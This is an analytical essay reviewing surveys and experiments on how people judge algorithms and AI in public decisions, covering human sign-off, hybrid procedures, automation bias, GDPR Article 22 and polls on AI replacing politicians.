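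People's opinions of wind power mattered far more than who proposed the sites. Each extra point of approval for wind power, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.88-point increase in decision favourability. People who trusted AI more also rated the process and the decision higher, and this link was stronger in the hybrid version than in the human one. The near-zero average differences may therefore hide opposite preferences among people with high and low trust in AI.

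### Police patrols, school places and refugees

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) examines decisions closer to everyday administration than those in the EU and wind-power experiments, which concern policies that affect everybody. The study varied both how much work the official does and who has the final say. The 1,598 participants came from MTurk, an American marketplace for small online jobs. Each read about one procedure applied to three tasks: predicting violent crime in different parts of a city, admitting students to a school according to their chance of graduating, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work.

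There were four procedures:

- Human only: an official, or a board in the school case, analyses the case in depth and decides.
- High involvement: an algorithm makes a prediction, but the human always does a separate analysis before deciding.
- Low involvement: the human can still decide differently, but usually relies on the algorithm alone and analyses only some cases.
- Machine only: the algorithm makes a final decision that no human can override.

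These descriptions make clear who has the final say, unlike the percentages in Horvath and colleagues' permit experiment. The algorithm has an advisory role at both levels of involvement and a sovereign role in the machine-only procedure. Participants did not learn the outcome of any case, so they could judge only the procedure. They rated its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Average fairness | Human only | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine only |
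|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three tasks | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Perceived fairness was 0.20 points higher with low involvement than with machine only, which is the best estimate here of the effect of giving a human the final say. This is about 0.13 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their own calculations. Perceived fairness was 0.36 points, or about 0.23 standard deviations, higher with high involvement than with low involvement, although the human has the final say in both. Careful review by an official thus raised perceived fairness nearly twice as much as the power to override the algorithm did.

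Even 0.20 points may be too high an estimate of the effect of the final say alone. Part of the difference may arise because an official sometimes analyses a case in the low-involvement procedure, while nobody does in the machine-only procedure. The estimate is also less certain than the others. It was statistically significant for the three tasks combined, including in an analysis that allowed for each person giving three ratings, but not for policing or refugee placement alone.

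All four procedures scored above the scale's midpoint of 4, so Americans in this sample considered even a decision that no human can override somewhat fair. In the 2024 survey, by contrast, most British respondents gave AI that replaces politicians the lowest possible rating. The two results are not directly comparable because one concerns fairness and the other support, and because school admissions do not involve elected office. The MTurk sample was also unusual in that 63% were men and more than three quarters reported at least a four-year college degree. Men and better-educated participants gave higher fairness ratings in this study.

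Putting a human in charge did not always raise ratings. In policing, the human-only and machine-only procedures were rated almost the same. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect a loss of trust in American police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. People who distrust the official have less reason to object to an algorithm taking over. Yet high human involvement had the highest rating in policing, half a point above a police officer working without an algorithm, so participants seem to have wanted the two to check each other.

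For school admissions, by contrast, respondents rated human-only decisions nearly as highly as high involvement and clearly above low involvement. The human decision-maker here was a board rather than a single official, and a group may seem less likely to be arbitrary. But the experiment did not compare boards with single officials, and the ratings may instead reflect a view that admissions are more important.

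Participants also rated how accurate they expected each prediction to be. High involvement scored highest (5.20 out of 7) and machine only lowest (4.83), though machine only did not differ significantly from human only (4.90). These expectations explain a good part of the advantage of high involvement over human only, but not the disadvantage of machine only, which stayed about the same when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared people who expected equal accuracy. Participants therefore objected to unreviewed decisions for some reason besides fear of mistakes. However, this evidence is correlational, and because participants rated accuracy just after fairness, one answer may have influenced the other.

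### Experiments with different results

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe several other experiments in which people had no preference for humans, or even preferred the algorithm. In a sample of 600 people, Simmons found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made by a judge alone and those made by a judge with help from a "computer program". This fits the finding that algorithmic advice reduces perceived fairness only slightly, but it is not evidence about algorithms that decide alone.

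Other results fit less well with a general preference for a human decision-maker. Araujo and colleagues found similar fairness ratings for humans and algorithms across several settings, and higher ratings for algorithms when the consequences were severe, as in the decision to bring criminal charges. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered university admissions by an algorithm fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In Miller and Keiser's experiment on traffic control, Black participants preferred cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that few local officers were Black. In each case, attitudes to the algorithm depend on the alternative, and a committee or police force may have a poor reputation.

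Attitudes also depend on the type of task. Nagtegaal asked public employees about decisions broadly within their own field of work and found that they considered humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to put into numbers and algorithms fairer for simple ones. The two articles that discuss this study disagree about how employees rated hybrid decisions, made by a human and an algorithm together. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that the hybrid scored between the human alone and the algorithm alone, and did not differ significantly from the human alone. Lünich and colleagues report that the hybrid was considered the fairest option in complex cases. They also mention an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which people rated human decisions above hybrid ones, so adding an algorithm as an adviser can lower people's ratings of a decision.

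### Judges and algorithms after ChatGPT

This evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. The wind-power study appeared in 2026, but its respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU respondents answered three years earlier still, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were presenting their study at conferences in 2021. Most participants had probably never used a program that could discuss their case in ordinary language, and may have imagined something closer to a calculator. A program that can hold such a conversation might seem more capable of listening, or its invented answers might make people more cautious.

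Earlier studies found that people usually regard human judges as fairer than algorithms, although *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) also identified circumstances in which an algorithm's court seemed no less fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether giving a human the final say closes this gap in perceived fairness. The 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation.

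Participants again rated the algorithm alone as the least fair. Giving a human reviewer the final say eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal. This agrees with the EU experiment, in which the hybrid and politicians alone had similar throughput legitimacy, and with the American study of public services, in which the low-involvement and human-only conditions had almost equal ratings.

An earlier version of the research varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, both with and without the algorithm, to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the judge's diligence. The researchers could therefore compare a hurried judge who had algorithmic advice with one who had none. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) announced this version for a seminar in September 2025, when it had more than 4,800 observations.

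The effect of adding a judge varied between groups. In the 2026 results, a human reviewer closed the gap completely for White and for conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. The earlier version had also found a smaller gap between human and algorithmic courts among Black participants than among White ones. Both findings would make sense if people with less confidence in judges are less reassured by having one involved. Similarly, in the policing task, participants rated an officer who decided without an algorithm no fairer than the machine alone. Confirming this explanation would require measuring confidence in judges separately.

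In the earlier American study, which covered policing, school places and refugees, an official who always analysed the case scored 0.36 points higher than one who did so only sometimes. In the court experiments, however, Chen and colleagues found that participants were not sensitive to how intensively the judge reviewed the recommendation. The results may differ because the studies described a light review differently. A judge who looks briefly at a recommendation has still seen the case, whereas an official who analyses only some cases leaves the rest to the algorithm. People may want a human to look at every case and care much less about how long the human spends on it.

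## Joint decisions and human sign-off

Researchers call a procedure "hybrid" if a human and an algorithm both take part in it, whoever has the final say. The city in the building-permit example could combine its official and its program in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | How the city handles an application | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | The program lists the roof designs that the city may approve, and the official picks one | Both: the official chooses, but only from the program's list |
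| Weighted vote | The official and the program each score the plans, and a high enough weighted average earns a permit | Depends on the weights |
| Mutual agreement | A permit takes effect only if both approve | Both: each can block a permit, and neither can grant one alone |
| Division by difficulty | The program settles easy applications and passes on hard ones | The program in easy cases, the official in hard ones |
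| Sign-off | The program proposes a decision, which takes effect once the official approves it | The official |

Small details can move an arrangement from one row to another. A menu of designs is only advice if the official may approve a design that isn't on it. If the menu is binding, she has less control the shorter it is, and with one option she has nothing to decide. When the official and the algorithm must agree, the effect depends on what happens if they disagree. If the application fails, the rule favours neighbours who dislike tall roofs over the homeowner who wants one.

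Dividing applications by difficulty splits the work between a program and humans, but they don't share authority over any single application. The program decides some applications alone and has no role in the others. Sorting the applications is also a form of power, because a program that sorts them determines which ones a human sees.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that some sign-off procedures require a human's approval before anything happens, while others go ahead unless a human vetoes them. The official has the final say in both, provided she can act before the decision takes effect. But if an official who handles permits is off sick for a week, no permits are issued under the first procedure, while the program's proposals take effect under the second.

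### What a share of the decision is worth

The weighted vote shows why a percentage is a poor description of authority. Suppose the official gives the plans a score h and the program gives them a score a, both from 0 to 100. The program's weight is w, and the city grants the permit if

w × a + (1 − w) × h ≥ 50.

If w is 0.25, the program's score has a quarter of the weight, but the official has the final say because she can always get the result she wants by choosing an extreme score. If she gives the plans 100, the total is at least 75 and the homeowner gets a permit whatever the program's score. If she gives them 0, the total is at most 25 and the permit is refused. The program affects the result only if the official's score is between about 33 and 67.

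If w is 0.75, the positions are reversed. A program score of 67 or more guarantees a permit, and a score below 33 guarantees a refusal. The official can change the outcome only when the program's score falls between these limits.

Respondents in the permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues may have understood the algorithm's share of the decision as a voting weight. In that case, raising it from 25% to 75% took the final say away from the official, while raising it from 75% to 100% took away only some influence over close cases. They may instead have pictured easy and hard files being divided between the official and the algorithm, in which case each extra 25 points moved the same number of applications to the algorithm.

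### Most experimental hybrids are advice

The hybrid procedures in the EU experiment by Starke and Lünich, and in the experiments on wind turbines, public services and courts, let a human overrule the algorithm but not the reverse. They therefore provide little evidence about attitudes to shared authority. Someone who is happy for an official to consult a program might be angry if the program blocked work on her roof that the official had approved, or she might welcome a second check on an official she distrusts. Researchers could test this by comparing two versions of a procedure in which the algorithm and the official both assess every case, but only one version gives the algorithm a veto.

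The three UK studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* come closer to measuring how people would divide a decision between AI and humans. Participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred AI that gives these people input and advice to AI that decides alone. The researchers conclude that people are sceptical of AI in the public sector but do not want to exclude it entirely.

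A small weight, like the shares in the permit experiment, could describe several arrangements. The preference for algorithms that advise over algorithms that decide alone is easier to interpret, but it doesn't cover the arrangements in between.

Respondents in the UK studies also thought that AI added less to the legitimacy of a decision than politicians, citizens or experts did. They thought AI contributed more to the results than to citizens' influence or the process, and they saw experts' contribution in much the same way. They also considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. These answers suggest that people see AI as a kind of expert, useful for working out how to reach a goal and less suited to choosing one. But they still gave human experts more weight, so they must care about more than expertise.

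### Trust in human-AI teams

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks between April and July 2026. Participants rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team to complete each of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas such as travel, work, personal finance and mental health. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The researchers described an AI agent as a program that can make decisions and take actions by itself to achieve a user's goals.

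Average trust was 3.41 for human workers, 3.43 for human-AI teams and 3.02 for AI alone. Trust was almost the same whether or not an AI worked with the human, but about 0.4 points lower when the AI worked alone. This gap appeared even though the survey's participants were unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it. The American and German experiments on government decisions found a similar pattern for fairness and throughput legitimacy.

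The trust question did not specify who would have the final say in a team. The researchers also asked how far the AI should take the lead if a team did the task, and the average answer was 2.65, slightly below the middle of the scale. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task. But people who thought a task required close collaboration wanted neither more nor less automation than others, once the researchers controlled for trust and other factors. How much work an AI does, how closely a human works with it and who is in charge seem to be partly separate questions.

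Participants who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task described in their own words how it should do it. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task or take some action for them. One person wanted an AI to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues interpret such answers as a preference for bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps the important decisions. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for a human. That figure probably understates how many people wanted such control, because the question was about how the AI should work and many may have taken their own control for granted.

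People's trust in human-AI teams for personal tasks may be a poor guide to their trust in official sign-off. Someone approving her own appointment knows what she wants and suffers if the AI gets it wrong, whereas an official approving a benefit claim may know little about the claimant, have many other files to finish and lose nothing by signing.

### An official who almost always approves

Much of governments' use of algorithms resembles human sign-off. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes algorithms in public administration as largely aids to human decision-makers, especially where the consequences are serious. The hard case is an official who can reject a recommendation but almost never does.

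Her approval rate does not reveal whether she is doing her job. Suppose the permit program makes 5 mistakes in every 100 applications, and two officials each change five of its recommendations. One reads every file and changes the five that are wrong, so no mistakes remain. The other changes five at random. On average she corrects 0.25 mistakes and adds 4.75 new ones, which leaves

5 − 0.25 + 4.75 = 9.5 mistakes.

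Both officials approve 95% of the recommendations. A third official approves all of them unread and leaves five mistakes, fewer than the second official does. All three have the final say, but only the third official's sign-off is purely formal.

Less frequent human review lowered perceived fairness in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, but less intensive review made no detectable difference in the court experiments. Neither team varied how often the human disagreed with the algorithm, so it is unclear whether people would still be reassured by an official who almost never rejected its proposals.

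### Green's case against human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that these policies give people a job they mostly cannot do. He examined 41 documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by machines, 14 emphasise that humans must keep their discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". None of those seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

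Green sees problems with each of these requirements. Reviewers in courts and welfare agencies can usually overrule the algorithm already, but studies find that they often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of an algorithm's output are meant to help people understand it, but they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. People who are supposed to weigh all the information tend to give extra weight to whatever the algorithm highlights, often without noticing.

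Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. Green mentions police officers in London who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

American judges make the opposite mistake by often rejecting the advice of algorithms that assess whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. When they do, they tend to detain people whom the algorithm would release. They often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

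Green notes that a judge who departs from a risk score is not necessarily wrong, because judges have to consider matters that the score leaves out. This defence is much less convincing for the racial differences. He also acknowledges a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a program that helps them choose which families to investigate.

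Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a poor algorithm look safe to use. (He also thinks it shifts blame for failures to junior staff.) The attitude experiments give this objection some support. Chen and colleagues found that even a minimal review makes a court seem fair, so a government could win acceptance for an algorithm by adding a review that doesn't improve its decisions.

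### Following wrong advice about aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) shows how often people give up a right answer because an algorithm disagrees. Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After giving an answer, they usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. One group was 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who took part in 2025. The other was a sample of 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who took part in 2022.

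The researchers focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. They report that people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of the public sample's trials and 3.9% of the cadets'. These figures appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier trials. About 45% of all trials came with AI advice, right or wrong, which suggests roughly 1,580 easier trials with advice, close to the 1,592 behind the 9.0%. A separate analysis by Kahn and colleagues is better for judging a human check because it covers only wrong advice. It estimates that the public followed such advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

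Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials in both groups. If only half of the advice was correct, they would have rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many people whose first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that it does not distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about over-reliance than about unjustified distrust.

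Members of the public relied on AI advice about as much as on human advice. They changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with advice from a human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. An official may be nearly as prone to approve a junior colleague's proposals without proper scrutiny as to approve an AI's.

Identifying aircraft in ten seconds is very different from assessing a benefit claim, and the cadets' better results may have several causes. They knew more about AI, identified more aircraft correctly in practice rounds and took part three years later. Their advantage remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge and practice scores, but the researchers accept that they cannot prove training produced it.

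### Redesigning the official's job

The most hopeful reply to Green is that oversight fails because governments design it badly. He accepts that some improvement is likely but says that how much is an open empirical question. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which makes it harder to agree without thinking. An agency can also provide supporting information without a specific recommendation, or train its staff.

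The aircraft experiment already used the first of these methods, since everyone had to answer before receiving advice. The public sample still followed almost a fifth of the wrong advice. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced that figure.

The cadets' results offer some support for giving reviewers better information. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but in only 4.6% when testing was still in progress. An official who knows where a program has performed badly might become more careful with those cases, but might also become too relaxed about the others.

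Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, which could make matters worse. The requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it makes disagreeing with the algorithm much more work than agreeing, so it could also discourage an overworked official from correcting a real mistake. Green lists it among the measures that deserve testing.

Green doubts that any design can solve the problem completely. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He also sees a contradiction in wanting an algorithm for consistency and a human for flexibility. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult a program that predicts rearrest. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge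 would have imposed it without the program. Green argues that there is no reason to use a risk score if it may never change a sentence.

The contradiction is less serious if the human and the algorithm have different jobs. The city's program could measure roofs while the official decides whether a house deserves an exception, perhaps because the extra storey is for a disabled parent. She then adds knowledge the program lacks, without having to redo its measurements. This division is harder to maintain with a risk score, because the score already seems to answer the question the judge has to decide.

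Green would move the main safeguard to an earlier stage. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. For the permit program, the city might mix applications with known errors into the official's files and publish how many she caught. Unlike their approval rates, these counts would distinguish the three officials in the example above.

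### When a signature counts in law

The difference between real and formal sign-off matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take the article's several exceptions as a sign that any right to a human decision may depend on the context.

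Read literally, the word "solely" would allow an agency to escape the restriction by adding an official who signs whatever the program produces. Regulators have rejected this reading. Green reports that a group of European data-protection authorities wrote in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise rejected rubber-stamping in 2020. Both expected reviewers to consider all the relevant information and to have the authority and competence to change the result.

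Under this approach, if the program settles easy applications alone, those decisions look solely automated even though an official handles the hard ones. A weighted vote might satisfy the literal wording even if the official's vote counted for only 5% and could hardly ever change the result. A Canadian directive that Green cites instead requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases at federal agencies. Sign-off would meet that requirement, at least on paper, but a procedure that gave the algorithm a veto might not.

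Many laws of this type also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Like an appeal, this leaves the initial decision to the algorithm, and it helps only those who know about it and have time to use it.

The regulators' guidance further warned that decisions might count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that frequent disagreement does not prove good oversight, and that an algorithm which needs constant correction should be improved or abandoned. A test based on agreement also penalises accuracy. If the city improved its program until it made one mistake in a thousand proposals, an official who read every file and caught every mistake would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as an official who approved everything without reading it.

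## Support for letting an algorithm decide alone

Few people chose to let an algorithm take important political decisions without a human check when surveys also offered other arrangements. Some earlier polls had suggested that many people would accept this. The best known, from IE University in Madrid, reported 25% of Europeans in favour in 2019 and 51% in 2021, but neither question clearly described an algorithm deciding alone.

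### What IE University asked

For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), researchers questioned 2,576 members of an online panel in eight countries. They asked how people felt "about letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour, though support varied widely between countries. (The country figures average 29%, perhaps because they leave out people who gave no answer.)

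An AI that makes important decisions sounds as if it has the final say, but respondents were not told whether a minister or parliament could change a decision before it took effect. The question also did not mention politicians. IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, made that comparison, and a World Economic Forum article on the poll, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, likewise described people who wanted AI to make policy "instead of politicians". But someone can favour letting an AI make decisions without preferring it to politicians. They might be happy for it to manage the electricity supply, for example, and still want politicians to run everything else.

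IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked people for their view of a smaller national parliament in which an AI algorithm would take over the seats that human members lost. The algorithm would have "access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 16% were strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States.

An algorithm with some of the seats in a parliament is closest to the co-decision role, because it votes alongside humans. Its power depends on how the other members vote. With 5 of 100 seats, for example, it would change nothing if the human members split 60 to 35, but it would decide the result if they split 48 to 47. The survey question did not specify how many seats the algorithm would get, so respondents could imagine anything from a minor party to a permanent majority. The title of IE University's press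 release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, described a much more drastic change than the proposal respondents had rated.

### A smaller parliament in the same question

König objects to the 2021 question because people could agree just to get a smaller parliament, possibly out of discontent with politics. Combining the two changes could also lower support, since a voter who likes AI may not want to lose her local representative.

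Researchers could separate the two changes by asking one random group about cutting seats and leaving them empty, and another about cutting them and giving them to an algorithm. If, for example, 45% supported the first proposal and 51% the second, the algorithm would have added only six points. IE University did not make this comparison, but another question in the same poll gives some indication. The university told people that AI is often more accurate than humans, and asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide on matters such as their welfare payments. The table shows the six countries included in both the 2019 and 2021 polls.

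| Country | AI makes important decisions, 2019 | AI gets seats in parliament, 2021 | AI rather than a human decides on welfare payments, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 22% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 24% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 37% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 41% |

Across the nine European countries in the 2021 poll, 51% favoured an algorithm in parliament but only 30% preferred one for welfare payments. Other surveys in Germany, Britain and Japan found the opposite pattern, with more support for AI in administration than for AI that takes politicians' decisions. König's objection would explain the reversal, because only the first proposal included a smaller parliament. But that proposal also kept human members, while the welfare question made people choose between a human and an AI, and some respondents may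 have liked having both.

The table also shows why the rise from 25% to 51% is not a trend. Support hardly differed between the two polls in Britain and the Netherlands but more than doubled in France, Italy and Spain. If growing enthusiasm for AI were the cause, it would have to have missed Britain and the Netherlands completely. It seems more likely that the new question appealed to people in some countries for reasons particular to those countries. The samples were small, at roughly 320 people per country in 2019 and 250 in 2021, judging by NBC Washington's reported total of 2,769 people in 11 countries. Gaps of less than about eight points between the first two columns could therefore easily be chance, but those in France, Italy and Spain are far larger.

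### Polls that offer human supervision

IE University writes new questions every year, so its surveys don't track attitudes to AI in government over time. For *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), the university asked people in ten countries whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision. This time, they could choose between a fully automatic process, AI with some human supervision, and no AI.

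| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing eligibility for immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Determining eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

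A majority accepted AI in some form for four of the six decisions, but no more than a quarter wanted any one of them fully automatic. Among people who accepted AI for a task, only 31% would leave it unsupervised for job seekers (24.5 ÷ 78.9) and about 20% for visas (9.8 ÷ 49.4). "Supervision" could mean anything from approving each decision to reading a monthly report, so the middle column doesn't show how many people want an official to have the final say. The first column is a better guide to support for the sovereign role.

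People who want both a human and an AI tend to choose one or the other when a poll has no middle option. This may be why 30% of Europeans chose AI for welfare payments in 2021, while only 12.4% wanted a fully automatic process in 2024. Something similar may have happened in Sweden. About three quarters of the Swedes in Sundberg and colleagues' survey accepted computer decisions about tax declarations. In IE University's poll of the same year, only 12.4% of Swedes wanted AI to process tax returns fully automatically, and another 46.5% wanted human supervision. "AI" may sound riskier than "computers", but many Swedes who approved of computer decisions probably assumed that an official would supervise the process.

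The 2024 IE University poll also asked people to imagine an app that suggests candidates based on their political opinions, then asked whether they would trust it "to vote for you if it were possible". Across Europe 21.2% said they would. The share was 34.8% among those aged 18 to 24, but only 7.0% among Britons. The app would decide only how its user votes, and humans would still be elected and govern.

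### Rating AI above politicians without choosing it

The ninth Global Dialogue (2026), a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, found the widest gap between approving of AI's decisions and wanting AI to decide. Its 1,103 participants, recruited through Prolific in 69 countries, also voted on one another's ideas. Two thirds were under 35, and the group was unusually urban and digitally engaged, so the results do not represent the population of the world or of any country.

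Of these participants, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Another 8.4% chose a human who decides for them. The published results do not break down the other 38.2%.

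Only 3.7% chose to let AI decide, so at least nine tenths of the people who thought it could decide better than elected representatives did not make that choice.

These answers are compatible because the two questions offer different alternatives. Suppose a woman expects decisions worth 3 out of 10 from her representatives, 5 from an AI, and 7 from herself if she has good information. She will agree that the AI could do better than her representatives, but she will still choose to decide for herself. A poll that compares AI only with politicians measures dissatisfaction with politicians as well as confidence in AI.

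Another participant might expect the AI to decide better than she would and still want to make the decision herself. The Global Dialogue did not compare the AI's expected decisions with participants' own, so it cannot show how common this is. The questions also covered different matters, and a person might let an AI replace a distant legislature but want her own say about the local park.

Reluctance to hand over decisions explains much of the low support for an AI that decides. Only 12.1% wanted anyone to decide for them, with 8.4% choosing humans and 3.7% choosing AI. AI's share of this group was 31%, not far below the 36.6% who thought AI could do better than elected representatives, but that is only about 40 of roughly 130 people, and more than twice as many chose humans. The 8.4% also doesn't measure support for parliaments, because residents can realistically settle a community matter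 themselves but don't have time to vote on every line of a national budget.

However, more participants wanted assistance from AI (47.8%) than from humans (28.0%) for decisions about spending local taxes. More also wanted AI assistance for local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. Participants therefore had little objection to AI itself, but they were less comfortable the more it stood in for them: 30.6% would let it generate their arguments, 26.6% would let it represent those arguments, and 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place.

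Support still depends heavily on wording and context. Given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules, one third (33.0%) preferred the AI. This AI also seems to settle the matter, yet it was about nine times as popular as the AI that decides on people's behalf. The existing rules probably reassured some participants, since someone had already made the political choices, and others may have wanted to avoid the meeting. By contrast, 13.5% would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by AI.

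### If the algorithm were more accurate

People might refuse to let an AI decide because they expect it to make mistakes. The Collective Intelligence Project therefore asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

Some people who did not answer "never" may be undecided, or may accept an AI judge only for parking fines. The 34.2% who did not rule out an AI that makes the rules are therefore an upper limit on support for one in this sample.

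Participants may also have doubted the assumption that the AI was more accurate, and pictured a real one that invents facts. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten European countries about a more extreme case outside politics, a choice between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and an AI boss "who is flawless". Of these adults, 90.3% chose the human and 9.7% chose the AI. Either very few people can imagine a flawless AI, or most people want something from a boss besides correct decisions.

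In politics, it is often unclear what accuracy would mean. A forecast of how many people a speed limit will save can be accurate, but no fact determines how many minutes of extra travel a life is worth. Sentencing involves both kinds of question, since a court may need to predict whether someone will offend again but must also decide how much punishment the crime deserves. Someone can therefore accept that the AI predicts better and still deny that it should choose the sentence.

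### The case for an algorithm that nobody can overrule

Supporters of letting an algorithm decide alone can argue that its main benefit is impartiality rather than accuracy. Politicians want to be re-elected, and some want money or jobs for their friends. An algorithm has no career, relatives or campaign donors, and it can apply the same criteria to everyone. These advantages matter to voters. When IE University asked Europeans in 2021 what would most improve people's belief in democracy, they ranked an end to corruption first and electing a strong leader last.

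By the same argument, having the algorithm only advise would not be enough. If the official in the building-permit example can change the program's decisions, a builder can still bribe her, because the power to correct mistakes also lets her do favours. On this view, giving a human the final say brings back the self-interest that the algorithm was meant to remove.

But the builder could bribe the people who set up the program, and perhaps get every one of his houses approved instead of just one. The World Economic Forum's article warns that algorithms can contain their programmers' prejudices, and that people can manipulate them to get the outcomes they want. An algorithm that nobody can overrule makes this worse, because officials who notice the favouritism cannot stop the next permit. Supporters could reply that a single program is easier to audit than hundreds of officials. That is a good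 reply if the program applies a published height limit, but a weaker one if it learned its rules from past cases and its reasoning is hard to follow.

IE University's 2021 survey described an algorithm that would maximise "your interests", which is also different from an impartial one. A tenant and her landlord may both want such an algorithm, but it cannot maximise the interests of both when it votes on rent control. Somebody has to decide how much each side's interests count. Some of the 51% in favour may have wanted a representative who was on their side rather than an impartial one.

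Survey evidence gives little support to the idea that people who have lost faith in politics would welcome an algorithm. Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind IE University's polls, said that the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians, but the poll did not test this. In König's German survey, disaffection with politicians did not predict support for replacing them with AI. In the Global Dialogue, 48.7% of participants said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Only 3.7% of all participants chose an AI that decides for them, so at least nine in ten of these discouraged people did not.

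In the 2019 results, about 70% of respondents wanted strong measures from their governments to limit automation, and 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions. Rubio and his co-author Carlos Lastra also saw a paradox in these results, because Europeans seemed disillusioned with governments but wanted them to limit automation. The two shares add up to 95%, so it is possible that no one held both views and that there was no paradox.

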